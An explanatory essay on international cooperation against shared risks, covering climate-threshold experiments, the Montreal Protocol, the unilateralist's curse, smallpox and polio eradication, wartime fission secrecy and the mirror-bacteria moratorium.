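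Eight of the ten groups reached 150 chips when the threshold and the loss were both known, and all ten did when only the loss was uncertain. In both groups that failed, one player gave much less than promised. A known threshold has this weakness because, if every contribution is decisive, one defector can waste all the others.

When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, none of the groups avoided catastrophe, whether or not the loss was also uncertain. With a known loss, players pledged nearly 16 chips each on average, more than in the games with a known threshold, but the average pool held only 77 chips. About 82 percent of players gave less than they had pledged. Players proposed an average target of 166, although 200 was best for the group. In questionnaires, they explained that a lower target seemed more credible and so more likely to get others to contribute.

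The players weren't purely selfish. Theory predicted that they would give nothing, and 30 percent did, but 36 percent bought exactly the ten cheap chips, which had almost no effect on the risk.

The same economists then looked for the level of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they kept the average threshold at 150 and varied the range around it. Each row below covers ten groups of ten students.

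| Threshold | Expected saving to a player from one more chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

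The net cost of an expensive chip is 95 cents in every row, so in theory behaviour should change between the second and third rows, and the students' behaviour did change there. The top and bottom rows have the same figures as in 2012, so Barrett and Dannenberg apparently reused those groups, and only the three middle rows are new evidence. Ten groups per row are too few to locate the exact dividing line, but the fall is hard to attribute to chance, and it came from widening the range by only ten chips.

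### From students to states

Later experiments found that poorer players carried a disproportionate share of the cost. *Resource heterogeneity* gave players between €20 and €60 to start with, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* used another version of Milinski's game. So reaching the target doesn't show that a group has shared the burden fairly, and states that feel exploited may not take part again.

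*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even if they came from different cultures. Committed free riders ignored the messages, but other players became more willing to keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, which accounted for the improvement. Two experiments in Spain used a longer version of the game. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes groups of six who played one round a day for 28 days and had to contribute half of their combined points each round to prevent a loss. Aron Szekely and colleagues, who ran the 2018 experiment, found that a higher risk strengthened the players' shared sense that everybody ought to contribute.

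An uncertain threshold can also be better than none. In a separate experiment by the two economists who designed the chip game, players cut more when a catastrophe was possible at some unknown point than when they faced only gradual damage, but they still didn't cut enough to be safe.

Results from a few students may not apply to states. Barrett and Dannenberg listed twenty related experiments, and all but one used students. A student in the chip game decides once, alone, with the price of a dinner at stake. A government has to satisfy voters and industries, but it also deals with the same rivals for decades, and can threaten them, pay them or sign treaties with them. States might do better than the students, who had none of those tools. On the other hand, the students were all in the same position and knew the price of every chip and the odds on every threshold, and governments rarely have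 that kind of information.

The experiments are therefore better evidence about incentives than about how often states will fail. Barrett and Dannenberg think that threshold uncertainty explains why countries agreed in 2009 to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged too little to do so. They may be right, but ordinary free riding would produce the same behaviour without a threshold, so we can't tell from the climate record which explanation is correct.

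The ozone treaty is more informative because it worked. Its negotiators didn't know a threshold either.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the usual coolants in refrigerators and propellants in spray cans. They don't burn, aren't very toxic and react with almost nothing near the ground. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it and reacts with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. The ozone layer absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

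Nobody had yet observed ozone loss. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985, twenty countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and information sharing but not to any cuts.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted such a hole, because modellers had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form over the pole in winter. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected changing winds or the solar cycle.

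Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole that month, and two weeks after the signing the scientists announced that ozone was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest, which pointed strongly to CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their talks because nobody could yet explain it.

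Halving CFC use was a political compromise, since nobody had identified a safe level. The negotiators therefore couldn't rely on self-interest the way the groups with a known threshold could. They had to change the incentives through the terms of the treaty.

### How the treaty changed the payoffs

The treaty's most important terms restricted trade with countries outside it. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from those countries. Later they had to stop exporting CFCs to them and stop buying refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from them. Outsiders that could show they were meeting the same limits were exempt. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if an outsider loses more from such restrictions than it gains by free riding, every country will want to join, provided it expects the others to join too.

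Suppose that staying out of the treaty saves a country 10, but that it loses 0.5 in trade for each country that joins. With ten members, an outsider loses 5 and does better to stay out, but with thirty it loses 15 and does better to join. The tipping point is twenty members, where the loss equals the saving. This game has two stable outcomes, like the chip game with a known threshold, but here the negotiators created the tipping point themselves and everyone could see where it was.

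Such a design still needs enough early members. The Montreal Protocol would take effect only when at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so the first to ratify didn't have to bear the cost alone. The threat to limit trade was also credible because members had their own interest in carrying it out. Without the limits, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their CFCs back to members.

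These terms did less to attract poorer countries, which used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. The delay reduced the cost of complying but didn't remove it, and China and India stayed out. In 1990, the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries would pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

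In the example above, if the fund pays 8 of the 10 that joining costs, a country saves only 2 by staying out, and the tipping point falls from twenty members to four. The money also pays for what countries need to comply. KT Press' *Rwanda PM* (2026) quotes a senior UN environment official as saying that the money has helped governments set up reporting systems and regulations, and has helped 127 developing countries collect and manage unwanted chemicals.

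The treaty dealt with scientific uncertainty through scheduled revision. It requires expert assessments at least every four years. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds all of them without new ratification. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996 for industrial countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

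This arrangement let governments begin with a modest promise while the evidence was weak and do more as it improved. Students in the chip game, by contrast, had to choose once and couldn't react when the threshold turned out higher than they had hoped. Ozone loss came with a warning and is slowly reversible, but revision would be of little use against a danger that gives no warning before it becomes irreversible.

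Every country in the world eventually ratified the treaty, and members have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

### A breach and two gaps

In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the concentration in the air of CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam, was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

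China's government shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the breach. The other members didn't retaliate by making CFCs again, which would have harmed them too. Exposure and China's interest in remaining a respectable member seem to have been enough to end the breach. But the breach went undiscovered for about six years, and some of the illegal CFC-11 is still inside foam, slowly leaking out. Montzka said nobody knows how much, and that a large amount could delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few more years, according to the South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*.

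Manufacturers can also release ozone-depleting chemicals without breaking the rules, because the treaty exempts chemicals used as raw materials for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would shrink. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that this use instead grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that at current rates these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. The treaty's members can close this gap, but the payoffs here are closer to the original dilemma, since each country's chemical industry gains from the exemption while everyone bears the damage.

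The other gap came from the substitutes. Industry replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which do less harm to ozone, and then with HFCs, which do none. Both are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFC use by about 80 percent by 2047, with later deadlines for developing countries. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

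The Kigali Amendment uses the same methods for a different goal. It staggers deadlines, draws on money from the Multilateral Fund, and from 2033 bars its parties from trading HFCs with countries that haven't ratified it. At least 164 parties have ratified it, by Carbon News' count. Iran hasn't, and Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reports that the head of its ozone unit blamed the delay on American and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure.

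Funding may become a weak point. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the fund's 2024–2026 budget at a record $965 million and cites the Environmental Investigation Agency's estimate that $1.23 to $1.69 billion will be needed for 2027–2029. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That would be a 28 percent cut, but the figure has the same digits as $965 million and could be a misprint. If it is correct, developing countries will have to pay more of the cost themselves just as demand for cooling is growing, and they will be more tempted to delay.

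### The state of the ozone layer

The executive summary of the newest expert assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2022 assessment projected that, if countries keep their present policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole.

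The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend, and a government that judged the treaty by one bad spring would wrongly conclude that its sacrifices had failed. The Antarctic hole was small in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). Scientists blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps the air over Antarctica cold. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels, the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger, according to an estimate in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

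### Were cheap substitutes enough?

The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, was far less successful. It required industrial countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, but set no targets for China, India or other developing countries. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far above its target, and faced no penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, plus another 30 percent of it, but could avoid this by leaving the treaty or refusing a later target. The treaty had no trade limits to penalize countries that stayed out. Countries that stayed in mostly met their targets, helped by the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc and by the financial crisis of 2008, but global emissions kept rising.

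One explanation for the difference is that replacing CFCs was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this case in 2007, using official and academic estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits to the United States. For the Montreal Protocol, the US government had estimated costs of about $21 billion and benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. Even acting alone, the country could expect benefits of well over $1 trillion. For Kyoto, the estimates were $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. By these estimates, the United States faced no prisoner's dilemma over CFCs, because the benefits of cutting them exceeded the costs whatever other countries did.

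This explains much of why rich countries signed, and it should discourage anyone who hopes to copy the treaty for a danger that is expensive to avoid. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, whereas almost every business and household burns fossil fuels. But good substitutes for many uses weren't on sale in 1987. DuPont cut back its search for them around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it when rules seemed likely. Its managers said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The treaty helped create that market, so the low costs were partly a result of the treaty itself.

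Cheap substitutes also don't explain why poorer countries joined. China and India had access to the same substitutes in 1989 as in 1990, but they joined only after rich countries had offered to pay. American cuts alone would have delayed most of the damage without preventing it, because other countries' CFCs would have kept accumulating. Foam makers in Shandong later went back to using CFC-11 because the legal alternatives cost more, even though China had ratified the treaty and officially phased the chemical out.

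## When a single failure anywhere undoes everyone's effort

The ozone treaty could survive the illegal use of CFC-11 in China because the harm builds up with each tonne emitted, so a country that complies still does some good when another cheats. With some other dangers, one failure can undo everyone else's work. Travellers can carry a contagious disease from the one country that still has it back to all the countries that had eliminated it. Similarly, a dangerous organism will exist if a single laboratory makes it, even if every other laboratory declines to.

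### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that each of *n* actors fails with probability *p*, and that they fail independently, meaning that one actor's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. Each actor holds out with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them hold out with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each actor fails | 10 actors | 50 actors | 100 actors | 200 actors |
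|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

When the chance of at least one failure is small, it is close to *n* times *p*, so doubling the number of actors roughly doubles it. With 200 actors, about as many as there are countries, keeping the total chance of failure at 10 percent would require each actor to have no more than one chance in 1,900 of failing. Adding years has the same effect as adding actors. If ten governments each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing in any one year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 63 percent.

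Real actors rarely fail independently, since governments read the same intelligence and laboratories copy one another's safety rules. Suppose 100 actors each have an average chance of failing of 1 percent a year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 63 percent. But if the risk is confined to one bad year in ten, when each actor has a 10 percent chance of failing, at least one failure is almost certain in a bad year and impossible in any other, so the overall chance is about 10 percent. If the actors always failed or held out together, it would be only 1 percent. The average number of failures is the same in all three cases, but correlation concentrates them in fewer years.

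When one failure is enough for disaster, it helps if failures tend to happen together, because a second failure does no further harm. Such clustering hurts when one success is enough, because every attempt may fail at once, as when all the observers of a transit of Venus are under the same cloud. But a shared mistake may also raise every actor's chance of failing, and clustering then helps little.

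### Weakest links

In a weakest-link problem, the party that does least sets the result for everyone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with an imaginary island whose residents each build the stretch of sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so a resident who builds higher than that gets no extra protection.

Nobody on the island wants to free ride, because the resident who skimps gets flooded too. The difficulty is trusting everyone else to contribute. Suppose ten parties can each contribute 1, and each gets 3 if all ten do. Contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others will contribute is more than a third. If they decide independently, each must be at least 88.5 percent likely to contribute. With a hundred parties, that figure rises to 98.9 percent. A large group can therefore give up on a task that every member wants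 done, just because the members doubt one another.

In an experiment published in 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had students repeatedly choose one of seven levels of effort. Their pay depended on the lowest choice in the group, and everyone would earn the most if all chose the highest level. In each of seven groups of 14 to 16 students, the minimum soon fell to the lowest level and stayed there. When students played in fixed pairs instead, 12 of the 14 pairs settled on the highest level.

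Many real weakest-link problems are easier than the experiment because people can help each other. The students couldn't do another player's work, but a resident of the island could help a poor neighbour build.

### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning party may also undo everyone's effort by acting when it should have held back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everybody, and each acts if they estimate the step's value to be above zero, so the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether the step is taken.

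Suppose the step's true value is −1, so nobody should take it. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An actor will go ahead only if the error is greater than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. By the formula for at least one failure, the chance that someone goes ahead is 58 percent with five actors and 97 percent with twenty.

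| True value of the step | One actor | At least one of five | At least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| +1 | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |

The errors cancel out on average, so a group that acted on its average estimate would usually be right. But the group's behaviour depends on its highest estimate, and the highest of twenty is usually far too high. Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes it as the risk that a winning bidder has paid too much, given that every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

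One example from Bostrom and his co-authors is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many settlers could have released them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting a dozen or two to do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

The curse also applies when any one party can block something good. In a Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. If a treaty with a true value of +1 needed approval from five countries with the same errors as before, at least one would wrongly refuse 58 percent of the time. The ozone treaty avoided this problem because it could take effect without every country's approval.

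### When to defer to the group

The simplest remedy is for the actors to pool their information and talk before anyone acts. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the actors may not know who the others are, and may still disagree after hearing everything. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, so sharing it would be the act in dispute.

Actors who can't talk to each other may still correct for the curse by asking what it would mean if their own choice were decisive. A choice to act is decisive only if nobody else acts, which suggests that the others judged the step to be harmful. Suppose the values of possible steps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates have the same errors as before. A lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate. In a group of two, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and in a group of four, only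 on one above 1. With four actors, the higher threshold lowers the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from about 50 percent to 9 percent, and leaves a 94 percent chance that somebody takes a step worth +1.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, develops this idea with a simpler example. Several scientists must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each scientist's private impression is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose there are five scientists and four of them follow their impressions. If the fifth likes the paper, the fifth's decision matters only if the other four dislike it. In that case, the paper has about a 4 percent chance of being good, so the fifth should stay silent. But if everybody reasons this way, the others' silence is no evidence of what they think, and the scientist should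 publish after all.

The way out of this circle is for each scientist who likes the paper to publish it only some of the time, with a probability of about 15 percent if there are fifteen scientists. By the post's formulas, this lowers the chance that a harmful paper comes out from 99 percent, when everybody follows their own impression, to about 43 percent. If the scientists had a way to vote, majority rule would lower it much further, to 2 percent.

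Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can do such calculations, and suggest that actors defer in their actions but keep their own opinions. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or, if they can't hold one, imagine how it would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would keep the chance of taking a step worth −1 at 16 percent, however large the group. A majority vote of five would lower it to 3 percent. National laws work less well for global dangers, since the country that most favors the step is also the most likely to permit it.

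Deference can prevent worthwhile acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and that it could strengthen groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on GreaterWrong, uses their admission that history doesn't clearly support them.

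They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. Earlier societies may also have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right balance. The draft adds that the many past gambles on new ideas may not have been independent, so humanity may in effect have made one big bet on science and won. Many people outside the government would have voted for Ellsberg's leak, so the answer in his case depends on who gets a vote.

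The last reply is the weakest, because an actor who can choose the electorate can usually find one that agrees. But the historical objection has less force for existential risks. If Galileo had been wrong about the Sun, he would have done little harm, and others would have corrected him. Nobody would be left to correct a step that ended humanity, so an actor should need much more than a favourable private estimate before risking one. Warning the world of such a danger is different, and a rule that let colleagues vote to silence the warning would make the danger worse.

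### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught its severe form. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it everywhere. He was speaking in Minneapolis at the height of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union had just returned to the WHO after years of absence. He quoted Thomas Jefferson, who had written to Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, that future nations would know the disease only from history.

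The Soviet Union eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s but had to keep vaccinating because travellers could bring it back. In the winter of 1959–60, a traveller brought it from India and started an outbreak in Moscow. Every country free of smallpox was paying for protection because the disease persisted elsewhere.

The member states adopted Zhdanov's plan in 1959 but gave it little money. In 1966 they approved, by two votes, an intensified programme costing WHO $2.4 million a year. When it began in 1967, smallpox was still established in about 31 countries and infected 10 to 15 million people a year. The American epidemiologist Donald Henderson led the programme. The United States was the largest donor of money and ran the campaign in twenty countries of West and Central Africa. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine while its military was secretly preparing smallpox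 as a weapon.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in every affected country. Officials reached that figure in parts of India, but the disease kept spreading among the unvaccinated. Poor vaccine quality was another problem, as no more than about a tenth of the supply in affected countries met the required standard when the programme began.

In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little smallpox vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then vaccinated the people around each patient and in the places where the patients' contacts were likely to go. The outbreak ended although coverage in the region was far below 80 percent. This method, called surveillance and containment, worked because almost everyone who caught smallpox developed a visible rash and few passed it on before they were ill,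 so teams could find each chain of infection. The vaccine also protected people who got it within a few days of exposure, and no animal carried the virus.

The method made the weakest country's task much easier because it no longer had to reach nearly everybody, but it did have to find every outbreak. In India in 1974, more than 100,000 workers went from house to house, eventually searching over 100 million homes. Teams offered rewards for reports of new cases, and in some villages they vaccinated people by force.

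No country could safely stop vaccinating against smallpox until every country had eliminated it. In 1972 a pilgrim returning through Iraq brought the disease to Yugoslavia, which hadn't had a case for four decades. The outbreak infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated about 18 million.

Ethiopia was one of the last countries to begin the smallpox eradication programme. Its health officials resisted at first because the local strain was mild and they cared more about malaria. Their reluctance made sense for Ethiopia alone, but every other country would have had to keep vaccinating if smallpox had persisted there. Foreign donors therefore paid for much of the work. In neighbouring Somalia, officials at first concealed cases in the capital. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali town of Merca, in October 1977.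 Smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected two more people the next year, killing one, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

The intensified programme cost about $300 million, roughly a third of which came from abroad. The United States alone had been spending an estimated $150 million a year to keep smallpox out. Rich countries would have gained even if they had paid the whole bill, and they could afford to help the countries where eradication was most likely to fail.

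That makes smallpox a hopeful case, but a fairly easy one. Eradication required patience and trust between rivals much more than resistance to temptation, because no country profited from having smallpox among its own people. The governments that let the others down did so through neglect or embarrassment. Eradication also created a new weakest-link problem, since many laboratories still had samples. Governments agreed to keep the virus in only two places, one American and one Russian, but in 2014 workers clearing a storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials.

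### Polio

Maalin recovered and later worked on Somalia's polio campaign. Health organizations had launched a global effort against polio in 1988, when the disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year, and hoped to finish by 2000. They have since eliminated two of the three wild types, but the third remains established in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 polio cases a year in the early 1990s and 31 in 2025, according to Geo News' *First polio case of 2026 confirmed in Sindh* (2026). But Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases in 2026 by late October, twice as many as in all of 2025. Afghan officials blamed the return of refugees from Pakistan.

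Polio is harder to contain than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so 42 cases imply several thousand infections, nearly all of them invisible, and so health workers also test sewage for the virus. By August, Pakistan had recorded only three cases in 2026 but had found the virus in 118 sewage samples, compared with 58 in Afghanistan, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026). Pakistan may have found more because it tests more sewage, but its low case count doesn't mean the virus has gone.

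The last carriers of the virus also live in places outsiders can't easily help. Militants have killed vaccinators in Pakistan, and distrust grew after 2011, when newspapers revealed that the CIA had used a fake vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. In 2003 the Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination for almost a year over rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. The virus spread from northern Nigeria and reinfected about twenty countries, as far away as Indonesia. Kano is one of thousands of local authorities that must all keep cooperating as long as the virus exists anywhere.

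### Fission secrecy

Whereas the polio campaign needs the weakest party to do more, the physicist Leo Szilard tried in early 1939 to get every party to do less. German chemists had just discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow and make a bomb possible. Several laboratories were rushing to count the neutrons.

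Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie on 2 February. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to very dangerous bombs, particularly in the hands of certain governments, and raised the possibility of keeping results private. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on a policy. Joliot-Curie didn't reply, and in March his team reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium released neutrons.

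Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editors to hold them back. Another refugee, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Europe to propose that everybody do the same. The British responded favourably. Joliot-Curie's team answered that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported on similar work. When the Americans explained that the report concerned a different effect, Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish anyway.

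On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. The Americans saw no more reason for silence and published too. That same week, two pairs of German physicists wrote to their government about uranium, and one pair mentioned explosives more powerful than any known. Historians often connect the letters to the French papers. But the discovery of fission was public, and capable German physicists would probably have measured the neutrons before long.

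This was close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse. Joliot-Curie did not want to arm Germany. He wanted credit for the discovery, but he also believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep quiet. Perhaps half a dozen teams could do the experiment, and a single refusal was enough to defeat the effort to keep the work secret.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss another physicist from the same year, Joseph Rotblat, who noticed the extra neutrons while working in Poland and decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues in Britain. The paper says this set off the British bomb project. That gives him too much credit, since the government acted mainly on a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in March 1940. Even so, Rotblat's private restraint lasted only until his own estimate changed, and others were free to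 change their minds too.

Secrecy worked better the following year. In the spring of 1940, Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish his measurement of how few neutrons graphite absorbs, which showed that graphite was suitable for a reactor. In June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, and British physicists protested. The American physicist Gregory Breit then organized a committee to review papers on uranium before publication, and journal editors agreed to cooperate. They recorded the date each paper arrived and could print it with that date after the war, so authors kept the credit for being first.

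Keeping Fermi's graphite result unpublished may have mattered a great deal. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Germany, probably using an impure sample, and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce, and the Allies attacked the supply in Norway. Fermi's figure would have exposed Bothe's error. Some historians think the secrecy made less difference, because another German physicist had identified the impurity problem and the army considered pure graphite too expensive.

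Withholding research could also draw attention to it. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried anything on fission and that the leading physicists in the field no longer appeared in them. He concluded that the United States was building a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so Flyorov's letter was only one of several warnings.

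Secrecy became easier in 1940 mainly because, after France fell, most of the physicists whose silence was needed worked in Britain or the United States and shared an enemy. They also kept quiet in order to build the weapon before Germany did. The episode is good evidence that scientists will withhold results from an enemy, but much weaker evidence about whether they could leave a weapon unbuilt.

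### Asilomar and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice tried to pause research before it caused any harm. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. The pause held until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions for most of the work. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

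Bostrom and colleagues cite Asilomar as an example of a group creating a way to make decisions together when none existed. But the pause required fairly little of researchers, since it lasted seven months and anyone who waited could expect to resume the work soon.

The second attempt has no such end date. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one without convincing evidence that it would be safe, and they supported the warning with a 299-page technical report. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack a mirror bacterium, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might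 not recognize it.

Some of the researchers had earlier hoped to make such organisms, but gave up that goal after working through the risks together. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a US government grant for mirror cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. Discussing the risks together is the first of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse, and here it changed the minds of people who were among those best placed to do the harm.

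In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum to develop rules, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. UNESCO's bioethics committee has joined many scientists in calling for a worldwide moratorium. Researchers have met to discuss the problem in Paris, Manchester and, in September 2026, Singapore.

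The United States has gone furthest in practice. A policy dated 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points to a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms. The ban covers federally funded work at home and abroad, and an institution that breaks the rules could lose funding eligibility for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

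No binding global ban exists, and much privately funded work falls outside rules of this kind. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes a 2026 report by the research organization RAND, which treats the creation of mirror life by any actor as a potential global catastrophe. The report recommends that the United States work especially with China, since a bloc of allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. It also rejects secrecy, arguing that the materials and skills are already spread around the world and that openness makes it easier for rivals to trust one another. Szilard's earlier attempt at secrecy failed even though it involved only a few laboratories.

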